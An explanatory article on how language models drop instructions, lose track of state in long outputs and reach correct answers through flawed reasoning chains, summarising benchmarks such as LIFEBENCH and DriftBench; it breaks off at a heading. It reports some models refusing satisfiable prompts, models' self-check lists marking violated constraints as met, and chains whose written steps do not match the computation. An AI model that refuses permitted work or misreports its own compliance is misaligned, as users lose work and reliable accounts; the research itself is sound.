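# How language models lose constraints and state in long outputs, and reach correct answers from flawed steps

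## What a language model remembers while it writes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a story from its opening. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now produce answers many pages long. Unlike most two-line replies, these answers require the model to keep following an instruction from the first line through to the last page, and to keep track of facts that change along the way, such as a running total or the location of a key. Models sometimes break the instruction, and sometimes write down a fact that is wrong or invented. They also sometimes reach the right answer even though their working contains a false step. All of this depends on what information the model can use when it produces the next word.

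### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The program turns the prompt into tokens, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, uses those scores to select one token, and appends it to the sequence. It then runs the same computation on the longer sequence, and continues until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit. The context is all the text the model can read on a given pass through the loop, including what it has written.

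The model cannot edit or delete text in this loop. If it writes a wrong number, it can only add a correction further down, and both numbers stay in the context. Numbers that were correct when the model wrote them also stay after they go out of date. For example, if a total rises from 21 dollars to 35, the 21 remains in the context, and only the surrounding words show that it is no longer the total.

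Tokens influence each other through a single operation, attention. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, give a compact account of it. In each layer of the network, every token gets three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, which information would be useful at this position), a key (what the token has to offer) and a value (the content it contributes). The program compares the query $q_t$ of the newest token with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, turns the results into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values $v_i$:

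$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key. A fixed linear map then acts on $o_t$. If three tokens get scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always sum to one, so a larger share for one token means a smaller share for the rest. An instruction at the top of the context therefore affects the next token only to the extent that the attention weights, which the model recomputes for each new token, give it a share.

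Since each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, its keys and values never change once computed. Programs therefore store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes the cache as written once per token and read at every later step. Even DeepSeek-V2, whose design keeps the cache comparatively small, needs 69,120 bytes per token, or about 7 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, so engineers compress the cache. Laus and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy at about 5.8-fold compression on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some other methods discard the entries of tokens that seem unimportant. A model using a cache reduced in these ways may have somewhat less information than the full text contains.

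### Why the written text is the record

The cache looks like a memory separate from the text, and in one sense it is not. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an analogy. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets completely, and in each interval there is time to read the board and add one word. Anything that the next interval needs has to be on the board. In their notation, with $S_k$ for the token sequence after $k$ steps and $\mathcal{M}$ for the model,

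$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". The cache adds nothing to this picture, because it contains only what the program could recompute from the tokens.

A language model's cached keys and values can carry partial results that never appear in words, and the model can use them when computing later tokens. But the tokens determine those results (leaving aside compression), and a human reader cannot see them without access to the model's internals and tools to decode them. The written text is the part that lasts reliably and that readers can inspect directly. In theory, some tasks force a model to write down intermediate results because little computation fits into one pass.

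Reading a model's text is also different from reading its computation. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) but adds ten to each one it writes and subtracts ten whenever it reads one back. Its notes would look wrong to anyone else, but the program could still use them to compute the right numbers. This thought experiment doesn't show how often real models do anything similar, but it does show that a model that wrote "24" did not necessarily compute with 24.

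### Chain of thought

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or chain, before they answer. At first users had to request it, with prompts such as "let's think step by step". A reasoning model writes a long chain by default because its developers trained it to with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split chains into small steps and counted an average of 456 when the reasoning model QwQ-32B worked on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Such chains also backtrack, re-check earlier lines and try alternatives.

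*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models use their written chain of thought as external memory and carry intermediate results forward in it. The most direct test is to alter the chain. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to multiply numbers digit by digit. The model struggled with factors of three or more digits when it wrote no chain, but was nearly perfect when it wrote one. It still did well when the chain was reduced to numbers and symbols. The researchers then replaced single values in the chains for four-digit factors. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was working out 8493 × 7, it wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as a program would if one of its variables were overwritten.

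The model did not always use the altered carry. Where one factor was 0 or 1, it had often learned a shortcut. When multiplying by 1, for example, it copied the other number and ignored the carry. So a written value usually affected what followed, but sometimes had no effect. This was one small model trained specifically on arithmetic, and the proportions surely differ elsewhere. The result shows only that both things happen, but that is enough to make a chain of reasoning hard to interpret.

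### Constraints and states

A constraint is a requirement, stated earlier, that the output must meet at some later point or throughout. A model drops a constraint when its output violates the requirement while it still applies. The state of a task is the set of facts that hold at a given point and change as the task proceeds. The true state is what those facts would be if every earlier operation were carried out correctly, and the claimed state is what the model writes or implies they are.

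A false claim about the current state may be an outdated value, which was true earlier but has since been overwritten, or a hallucinated state, which nothing in the context has ever supported. Yang and Ettinger (2023), in *Can You Follow Me?*, observed hallucinated states in a controlled test of that year's ChatGPT. They described ten boxes and ten keys, had an agent open a box and take a key at each step, and asked the model to list all twenty facts. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 92% of the individual facts right but the complete list right in only 22% of cases. Some errors were what they call hallucinated updates, in which a fact changed from right to wrong although no step had affected it. The model is now obsolete, but any model that makes occasional errors would show a gap between these two percentages, because one wrong fact makes the whole list wrong.

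Constraints can also go out of date. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests a safeguard that reminds the model of the current rules by showing it a stored list. When the experimenters changed a rule but left the old one on the list, the models enforced the old rule in 74.3% of cases, across seven models and five scenarios. The models made these errors by following the outdated list, and the figure fell to zero when the list was corrected.

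These failures differ from false beliefs about the world. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle lacks a fact, and a reader cannot find the mistake by checking the context. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests the contrasting case, in which the context contains the answer. Its prompts state that one key has the value "apple", add filler and a second key with another value, and then ask for the first key's value. With 1,024 tokens of filler between the parts, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 prompts correctly. When the right value was restated closer to the question, it answered 399 correctly. Neither version required knowledge of the world. The models were tiny and the task artificial, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction still applies to them. The error taxonomy *HAD*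 (2025) also separates these failures from factual errors. It has separate labels for breaking a stated requirement and for contradicting the input, which a reader can identify from the input alone.

Slips in calculation are harder to separate from state errors, because a slip often causes the state error. In a slip, the model has the right inputs but gets the operation wrong, for example by adding 21 and 14 to get 33. From the next line on, 33 is a false claimed state, and adding to it correctly gives another false total. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, labels such inherited mistakes "cascade errors". Together with failures to recall earlier information and failures to select or update the right state, they made up between 52% (for GPT-5.4) and 69% of the turns that models got wrong, and cascade errors were the largest group among them. Another model labelled the errors,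 and a human audit found fair agreement with its labels. Invention, in which a model uses values or constraints that appear nowhere in the problem, is a different kind of error. The checklist in *NeuReasoner* (2026) lists it separately from arithmetic mistakes, and *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) scores unstated assumptions separately from dropped constraints.

### Five dinners

Suppose a user lists dishes with their prices and asks for five peanut-free dinners that cost at most 60 dollars altogether. The model picks five dishes and keeps a running total.

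| Dinner | Price | True total | Total the model writes | What else it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 21 | |
| 3 | 14 | 35 | 33 | |
| 4 | 11 | 46 | 46 | "serve with peanut sauce" |
| 5 | 8 | 54 | 54 | "use the rice already at home" |

The peanut sauce in dinner four is an example of a dropped constraint, because it violates a requirement that the user stated and that still applies. The error need not involve any belief about peanuts, and it is not an arithmetic mistake.

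The rice is a hallucinated state. The user never mentioned any, so nothing in the context supports the claim, whether or not it is true. The error can also break the budget. If there is no rice in the cupboard and a bag costs 8 dollars, the bill comes to 62 dollars, which is over the limit.

The total of 33 after dinner three is wrong, but the final total of 54 is correct, so anyone who checks only the end of the plan will miss the error. This is a flawed chain with a correct answer, and the 33 is its first error step, the earliest step that contains a false claim.

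The line after it is odd, because adding 11 to 33 gives 44 and the model wrote 46. Either the model did not use the written total (it could have added up the four prices again, since they were all still in the context), or it used the total and made a second mistake of exactly two dollars that cancelled the first. It is impossible to tell which from the text alone, but an experiment could settle it by changing the 33 to 43, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether it writes 46 again. Boman proposes this kind of intervention as the way to test whether later computation depends on the visible text.

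Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They changed a number in a correct chain of reasoning, let the model continue, and read the results by hand. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it, and sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, as in the dinner plan. GPT-4, the only model they tested on this point, recovered most often when the right number still appeared earlier in the text, which favours the re-adding explanation over the lucky second mistake. The experimenters had planted these errors, however. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for silent repairs of mistakes that models had made themselves, and found none except on problems that were probably in the model's training data. Memorisation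 cannot explain a shopping list made up on the spot. An error can also fail to matter for other reasons, such as when nothing later depends on it.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose the user fixes the first four dinners, which cost 46 dollars in total, and insists on salmon for the fifth, which costs 16. The total is 62 dollars, so no plan can include the salmon and stay within the 60-dollar limit. If the model reports the conflict and either exceeds the limit or leaves out the salmon, it has violated a requirement but has not dropped it in any useful sense. An automatic check that compares the total with 60 will still record the 62-dollar plan as a failure. If the user had left the other dinners open, the model could have chosen a cheaper dinner for Monday and kept the salmon within the limit. Exceeding the limit would then count as dropping it, even if the model reported a conflict.

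In the other case, a chain contains false statements on purpose. To show that a sixth dinner is impossible, a model may write: "Suppose there is a sixth. The cheapest remaining dish costs 7 dollars, so the total is then 61. That exceeds 60, so there can be no sixth." This is a proof by contradiction, so "the total is then 61" is not an error, although the true total is 54. Lee and colleagues found 161 such proofs in 1,260 chains, along with 2,514 passages that tried out one possibility after another. They argue that graders should treat what follows from a deliberately false assumption differently from an ordinary mistake. The chain goes wrong only if it keeps using the assumption after the proof ends, for example if the final shopping list includes ingredients for six dinners.

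## How constraints are dropped as the output grows

The user who asked for five dinners set two requirements, which a model can break at different times. "No peanuts" applies to every line, so a single mention of peanut sauce breaks it. The 60-dollar limit applies to the whole plan, so the model can exceed it even if no single dinner does. If the user had also asked for a shopping list at the end, the model would not have to act on that instruction until it had written all five dinners.

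A program can check all three kinds of constraint if the wording is precise enough.

| Where the constraint applies | Example | What the program does | When failure is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | never use the letter "k" | searches the text for "k" | at the first "k" |
| At one later point | section 12 must contain "lighthouse" | finds section 12 and searches it | when section 12 ends without the word |
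| To the whole output | exactly 50 words | counts the words | at the end, or at word 51 |

Even simple programs for checking constraints can misjudge answers. Vasileva (2026) wrote programs to check 36 kinds of constraint for *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*. In an audit of an earlier version with 30 kinds, about 10% of the recorded failures were disputed. In nearly two thirds of the disputed cases, the model obeyed a rule and then broke it in a comment about having obeyed it, such as "Note: I wrote this without using the letter 'j' anywhere". In the later version, models put their answer between tags, and the programs normally check only that part. The programs can also be too lenient. When a prompt asked for blocks of code, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty ones.

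### Documents of up to 500 sections

LongGenBench (Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models follow complex instructions when writing outputs of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues published a different benchmark under the same name that year. Theirs puts many existing questions into one prompt and has the model answer them one after another, so scores from the two are not comparable.

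LongGenBench scored one output per prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, ran each request five times, because a model may finish a document on one attempt and leave it unfinished on the next. They asked for documents of 5 to 500 sections and up to about 100,000 words. A section might be a chapter of a novel, a day in a diary or a floor of a skyscraper. In one version of the task, they gave randomly chosen sections three constraints each: start with a given letter, include a given keyword and keep to a given theme.

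Most models followed these constraints in documents of 5 to 50 sections. Beyond 100 sections, the number of correct sections levelled off, although longer documents had more sections with constraints. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 got fewer sections right in documents of 500 sections than in documents of 200. The 500-section task had constraints on 100 sections, and no model got more than 40 of those right.

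At least 60 of the 100 keywords were missing, partly because models left out many of the sections that should have contained them. When He and colleagues asked for 100 sections without the extra constraints, GPT-4o mini wrote 7 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 21. LongWriter-8B, which its developers trained for long outputs, wrote 45. The researchers also saw models drift from an assigned theme towards whatever the story had been about so far, so some of the sections they did write broke their constraints. The total of 40 doesn't show how many failures came from missing sections and how many from drift.

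In one run, Qwen2.5-7B was asked to write a diary covering 40 days but began a fantasy story instead. It broke off in the third chapter and wrote a follow-up question from an invented user. In another run, it wrote ten chapters of a story, skipped to "Chapter 40" and added the end-of-document marker. A program that checked only for chapter 40 and the end marker would have passed that output.

He and colleagues could prevent many of these failures with a small program that keeps track of the sections for the model. It blocks the stop marker until the last section has begun. Once the current section is long enough, it also raises the scores of the tokens that start the next section's title. With this help, the average output of Qwen2.5-7B in the 100-section task rose from 445 words to 15,651. The model itself had not changed, so it had been capable of producing far more text than it did. What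 it lacked was a reliable way to keep going and to move on to the next section. (He and colleagues link the failures to falling attention to the instructions, but describe that evidence as correlational.)

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and several have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so current models may exceed the result of 40 out of 100.

### Why word counts are hard

Length is the most common constraint on a whole output. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models 10,800 prompts that asked for between 16 and 8,192 words (characters, in Chinese). The prompts asked for exactly that length, at most that length or at least that length. For each output the researchers computed the length deviation

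$$LD = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{constraint}}}{L_{\text{constraint}}}$$

and turned it into a score out of 100. For exact lengths, the score is $100\,e^{5\,LD}$ when the output is too short and $100\,e^{-2\,LD}$ when it is too long. An answer 20% too short therefore scores 37, while one 20% too long scores 67. Zhang and colleagues chose the milder penalty for long answers because a user can cut surplus text.

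When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. The best was o3-mini, a reasoning model, with 75.4. Scores were much higher for "at most" limits, which a model can satisfy by stopping early. GPT-4o scored 97.0 on "at most", 72.6 on "at least" and 49.1 on exact lengths. Most models handled short lengths reasonably well but got much worse beyond some threshold. Almost none reached the maximum output length its vendor claimed.

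Zhang and colleagues conclude that models cannot accurately tell how many words they have written, and suggest that this contributes to the failures. This fits the way models generate text, because the loop that produces tokens keeps no word count that the model could use. The model has to estimate the count from the text or write down a running count as it goes. Reasoning models have room to write a running count before they answer, and the researchers attribute part of their advantage to adjusting the length in intermediate steps. However, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 47.7 on exact lengths, while the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.3.

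Vasileva's newer tests found a similar pattern in short texts. One constraint required the text to include the sentence "This text contains exactly N words", with the correct number for N. Across 15 models, only 22% of answers met this constraint when it was the only one. When the only constraint was a number of sentences or paragraphs, the same models met it almost every time, so they could apparently keep track of a few large units but not dozens of small ones.

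Some models barely adjust their output to the requested length. When He and colleagues sampled their base model ten times per prompt, it wrote 870 words on average for a target of 2,000 and 913 for a target of 16,000. The outputs for the longer target varied little from run to run, so measuring only that variation would make the model look stable even though it failed in the same way each time.

### Instructions that fall due later

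Psychologists call remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home, prospective memory. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) looked for similar behaviour in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, a public collection of prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check. A typical prompt asks for an essay in capital letters or a song that ends with a set phrase. Mittal then added another task to the end of each prompt, such as a trivia question, an article to summarise or a series of school maths problems.

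The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the formatting instruction.

| Maths problems added | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| 1 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |

All three models did worst with five problems, but only o4-mini got worse with each increase. The other two did better with three problems than with one. That may be noise, because the figures for the longer series are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for o4-mini with five problems runs from 54% to 80%. Answers also got longer as problems were added, from an average of 538 tokens with none to 1,150 with five, so the experiment can't separate the effect of harder work from the effect of more text.

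The drop in compliance depended heavily on the instruction. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek's success at ending on a required phrase fell by 50 percentage points, and at producing the right number of bullet points by 44. Llama's success at writing the answer in JSON, a data format, fell by 50. No model got worse at avoiding banned words, and only DeepSeek got worse at avoiding commas, by 11 points. Mittal's explanation is that a ban is relevant to every token, whereas an instruction about the ending becomes relevant long after the model has read it. The evidence for this is thin, because there were only six prompts of each type, and the JSON and bullet-point instructions are not really about the ending.

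Some of the recorded failures may come from ambiguous prompts rather than forgotten constraints. In one prompt, the user asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great, told the model to finish the song with "Peace!" and allowed no words after it. The added task was to summarise a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which the program counted as a failure. The user had asked for both in that order, so the model could reasonably have taken the rule to apply only to the song. Other cases are more clearly failures. When a prompt banned commas "in your response", the model wrote one sentence without commas, then a maths solution containing two commas.

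Mittal read all 187 cases in which a model solved the added task but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In the two largest groups, with 55 and 51 cases, the model typically followed the rule in the first part of the answer but not in the second. In another 44 cases, it produced the required ending and then kept writing. In many of these cases the model had evidently processed the instruction, since it followed it for part of the answer.

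Mittal also tested prompts that put the formatting rule at the top, under a heading in capitals, and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. These prompts left out the original writing task, so a model that previously had to write an essay and solve a maths problem now only had to solve the problem, and its average answer shrank from 624 tokens to 317. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often above the level with no added task, but this gain combines the effect of the reminder with that of a shorter and simpler task.

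A smaller experiment changed only the reminder, adding or omitting that final sentence in prompts that combined one to five formatting rules with up to three maths problems. The reminder raised the share of answers that met every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In one setting, DeepSeek's share fell from 70% to 40% with the reminder. These averages are rough, because each setting had only ten prompts and some settings were at 100% without the reminder. Still, they give much less reason to expect a single sentence to fix the problem.

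The number of rules mattered more. With no maths problems, o4-mini always followed a single rule but followed all five in only 55% of answers. Adding three maths problems lowered that to 32.5%. Llama's rate fell from 95% to 75%.

### Many constraints at once

Some of this decline follows from arithmetic. If a model meets each of $k$ constraints with probability $p$, and success on one has no bearing on success on another, the probability that it meets them all is

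$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k.$$

A model that meets each of eight constraints 95% of the time meets all eight 66% of the time. If it meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all eight 43% of the time, and at 80% this falls to 17%. To meet all eight in 90% of its answers, the model would have to meet each one about 98.7% of the time.

Vasileva tested how well this describes real models, using 15 of them and up to 12 constraints at once. The texts were short (prompts that set a word count asked for 40 to 60 words), so output length played little part. The main results exclude combinations that were impossible to satisfy. On average, the models met about 71% of constraints given singly. With eight at once, they met 40.7% of the individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of answers. Answers that meet every constraint thus become rarer as constraints are added, both because each one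 is less likely to be met and because more of them must be met together.

The formula still gives only 0.08% (0.407 to the eighth power), about a seventieth of the measured 5.7%. One reason is that 0.407 is an average over strong and weak models. At this level, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of individual constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%, and the strong models account for most of the complete successes. Applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging the results gives about 1.5%, which is closer but still too low.

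So failures must also cluster, with some answers failing several constraints and others none. This happens even within a single model. GPT-5.5 met each of six constraints 85.8% of the time. If failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of answers, but it did so in at least half. Some prompts contain easier constraints than others. Some constraints also depend on the same feature, so an answer with the wrong number of sentences may fail both a rule about sentence count and one about the sentences' first letters. Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between pairs of constraints is only 0.067. That is fair for pairs, but eight constraints form 28 pairs, and small positive correlations can add up. The formula explains why joint success falls steeply, but it doesn't predict the exact rate well.

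GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, fell below half in joint success at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Some of these failures had causes other than dropped constraints. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, although those prompts could be satisfied. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, so it had often run out of tokens before finishing under the lower limit.

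Models also met some constraints more reliably than others. They almost always wrote the required number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so 40% of the time across all prompts that included it. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell much less, from 98% when the ban was the only constraint to 87% when there were eight or more constraints. Mittal also found that bans on words are robust.

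Bans on a letter are harder to classify because Vasileva gives two figures for them that seem to conflict. Models avoided the letter in 47% of answers when that was the only constraint and in 45% when there were at least eight, so they kept about 95% of their original success rate, which is the first figure. The second, 48.6 percentage points, is the gap between the average partial score, which gives credit for near misses, and the share of answers that passed. It does not measure the effect of adding constraints. The partial score was close to 100, presumably because one forbidden letter barely lowers it, while only about half of the answers avoided the letter entirely.

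Letter avoidance is therefore difficult on its own and hardly gets harder when other constraints are added. Vasileva's text nevertheless lists it among the constraints that degrade fastest, which these pass rates contradict. When models tried to avoid the letter and failed, about 71% of the violations fell in the first fifth of the text, so the constraint did not weaken over the course of an answer either.

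Vasileva then tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking the model to plan first made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer let two of the three models handle one more constraint before joint success fell below half. Generating five answers and counting the prompt as solved if any of them met every constraint raised that limit by one or two constraints. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time, since $1-(1-0.2)^5 = 0.67$. The measured gains were about two fifths of what independent attempts would give. The five answers to a prompt nearly always differed in wording, but they tended to fail together.

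The formula for joint success also applies to a single constraint that must hold in many places. If a model keeps each dinner free of peanuts 99% of the time, independently of the others, a plan for five dinners will be peanut-free 95% of the time and a plan for a hundred only 37% of the time. Longer plans can therefore fail more often even if the model is no more likely to make a mistake on the hundredth dinner than on the first. To show that the model loses track of an instruction as it writes, an experiment would have to find that later dinners contain peanuts more often than earlier ones, counting only the dinners the model actually wrote.

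## Whether a dropped constraint was forgotten or only not applied

A model that writes "serve with peanut sauce" in the fourth dinner may have lost track of the user's ban on peanuts, or it may still have the ban available but fail to apply it. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers measure recall (whether the model can restate the constraint when asked) separately from adherence (whether its output obeys it).

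To test whether a model can still state a rule while it works, an experimenter can make two copies of the text so far, ask the model to restate the rule in one, and have it continue the work in the other. The restatement must stay out of the working copy, where it would act as a fresh reminder. The model may restate the rule and obey it, restate it but break it, obey it but fail to restate it, or do neither.

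A model can easily restate a rule that is still in its context, because it only has to find the rule and copy it. (Compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, can remove the rule from the context.) A correct restatement therefore shows that the model can find the rule when asked about it, but not that the rule influenced the sentence that broke it.

### Research proposals under pressure

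*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) used forks to test seven models on research proposals. Its benchmark, DriftBench, has 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has an objective, three to five banned moves and five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size. Each model worked on every brief twice under each of four conditions, which gave 2,116 usable runs.

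| Condition | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Single-shot | asks once for a proposal |
| Neutral | holds a six-turn conversation and only says "Continue." |
| Pressure | holds a six-turn conversation with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component" |
| Checkpointed | applies the same pressure, with two extra turns that take the model back to the brief |

After each of the first five turns, the model was asked in a forked copy of the conversation to restate the brief's objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. Recall was almost perfect, and the last restatement was 97.3% accurate on average. The shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose restatements often hit an output limit but passed when the limit was raised.

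A judge (a language model that grades another model's output) then scored the final proposal's adherence from 0 to 4. Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate and adherence scored below 4. The table gives the percentage of runs under pressure that met this definition, as scored by two judges that read the same proposals.

| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
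|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 96.1 |

Four of the seven models exceed 50% with one judge and six with the other. GPT-5.4 graded about half a point lower than Opus on average, but 84.5% of the scores were 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off, so a small difference in strictness moved many runs across it. The judges agree much more closely on the effect of pressure. Average adherence fell from 3.77 for single-shot proposals to 3.45 under pressure in Opus's scores, and from 3.24 to 2.90 in GPT-5.4's. The evidence that pressure lowers adherence is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any percentage in the table.

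The word "violates" is also too strong. On this scale, a 3 means the proposal broke no hard constraint but stretched one or handled it ambiguously, and 91.1% of the runs counted under Opus scored 3. Human raters were harsher than the judge. They found at least one outright violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure (37%), compared with 2 of 26 single-shot proposals (8%). Those figures probably come closest to what a user would call a broken constraint, but the samples are small and the raters disagreed a lot. In one set of 55 proposals, one rater marked 31 violations and another marked 86.

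The rate also needs a baseline. In a small pilot with coding tasks, Gemini Flash-Lite fell short in 16 of 20 runs under pressure, similar to its result on research proposals, but also in 19 of 20 runs when the user asked only once, so pressure can't have been the reason.

Kruthof had every turn scored for two of the models. Flash-Lite's share of imperfect proposals rose from 42.1% after the first turn to 78.9% after the second, when the user first pushed for changes, and then only to 86.8% by the fifth. There was no such jump when the only prompt was "Continue." GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed in either condition. Flash-Lite's sudden jump and later plateau look more like a model giving the latest request priority over the brief than one gradually forgetting the brief as text accumulates, and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Kruthof leaves the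 cause open.

If the models had only forgotten the brief, reviewing it should have fixed the proposals. In the checkpointed condition, Qwen3's rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%. Claude Sonnet's fell from 98.7% to 86.8%, with GPT-5.4 as its judge. Llama's hardly changed (93.4% to 92.1%), and Gemini Pro's stayed at 25.0%.

The models also had to end their proposals with a checklist of the constraints. Across five commercial models, the judge found 282 constraints that a proposal had stretched or violated. The checklists included 229 of these, marked 223 as met and flagged none as a problem, so users couldn't rely on them to find these cases. The models may not have checked, or they may have considered a stretched constraint to be met, which is plausible given how many of the cases were stretches.

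### Standing rules in longer conversations

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, cited earlier for its tests of outdated rule lists, also tests longer conversations. The user sets one standing rule at the start: a numerical limit, a format, a persona, a fact to remember or a conditional rule. The conversation continues on related topics without repeating the rule, and the test comes at turn 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12. Each of the seven models took 125 of these tests.

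The distance made almost no difference. On average, the models passed 90.9% of tests at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Results varied far more between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed every test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 62.4% and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. In 70 of those 79 failures, the model restated the rule correctly in a forked copy. The researchers conclude that the models mostly remembered the rule but failed to apply it.

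That conclusion is less certain than 70 out of 79 suggests. To pass, an answer had to obey the rule and also deal properly with the user's current question, so it could fail without breaking the rule. In a smaller audit that scored the two separately, 30 of 70 answers failed overall but only 13 broke the rule. The recall figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini restated the rule in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test, but in none of its ten tests in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed the rule in six of its ten audit tests but restated it in none of those six. In one of the published examples, it refused to state a rule that it was following, so a recall question may partly measure whether a model will reveal its instructions.

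The comparison between types of rule is not usable because the text and the tables give different category averages, and GPT-5.4-mini scores 98.4% overall although its five category scores average 89.0%.

A follow-up test is cleaner because a program directly checked whether the answers followed the rule. It used six models, excluding Gemini, with twelve numerical, format and conditional rules and conversations of up to 50 turns. At turn 50, the models broke the rule in 7 of 72 tests and restated it correctly all seven times. Five of the seven failures involved a rule that required the model to count something in the answer it was writing. The word-count tests showed that models are bad at this even when the instruction is fresh, so in those five cases the model may well have remembered the rule, tried to follow it and miscounted. A correct restatement can't rule that out. Testing the same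 rule in a new prompt, without the earlier conversation, would show whether the model can follow it at all.

The researchers also tried to repair the failures by sending a reminder that restated the rule, described it as currently active and asked the model to "resume full compliance". Based on their percentages, this restored compliance fully in 49 of the 79 cases, partly in 18 and not at all in 12. Gemini recovered fully in 25 of its 47 cases. The effect was much larger than Mittal found for a sentence that only told models to follow the formatting instructions. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because Mittal's reminder was in every prompt and this one was sent only after a failure.

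If the models could already restate most of these rules, the reminder can't have worked mainly by supplying lost information. It also moved the rule to the end of the context and made it the subject of the latest message, which may explain some of the gain. Some may also come from the second attempt itself. A message that asked the model to try again without mentioning the rule would test this.

The full version of the stored-list safeguard also rewrites the rule as a checkable condition and allows up to two retries if the answer fails it. At turn 12, this raised Gemini's pass rate from 54.0% to 78.4%, compared with 65.6% for the reminder alone.

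### From conversations to one long output

Both studies tested conversations in which a user kept making new requests, rather than a single long document. In DriftBench, those requests tended to pull the model away from the brief. A model listing a hundred dinners in one response gets no such requests. The nearest equivalent is DriftBench's neutral condition, where adherence was about a third of a point higher than under pressure, so the pressure results probably overstate how often a model would drift in an uninterrupted document. A number of turns also can't be converted directly into a length of text, since a turn can contain twenty tokens or two thousand.

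The distinction between forgetting a constraint and not applying it carries over from conversations to long documents. In both settings the model reads the original rule together with everything it has written since, and an experimenter can fork a document after its fiftieth section as easily as a conversation after its fifth turn. The text already written can also pull the model away from the rules, as in the stories that drifted from their assigned theme towards the plot so far. It is still uncertain how often a model would restate the theme correctly after drifting from it.

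### Does attention to the constraint fade?

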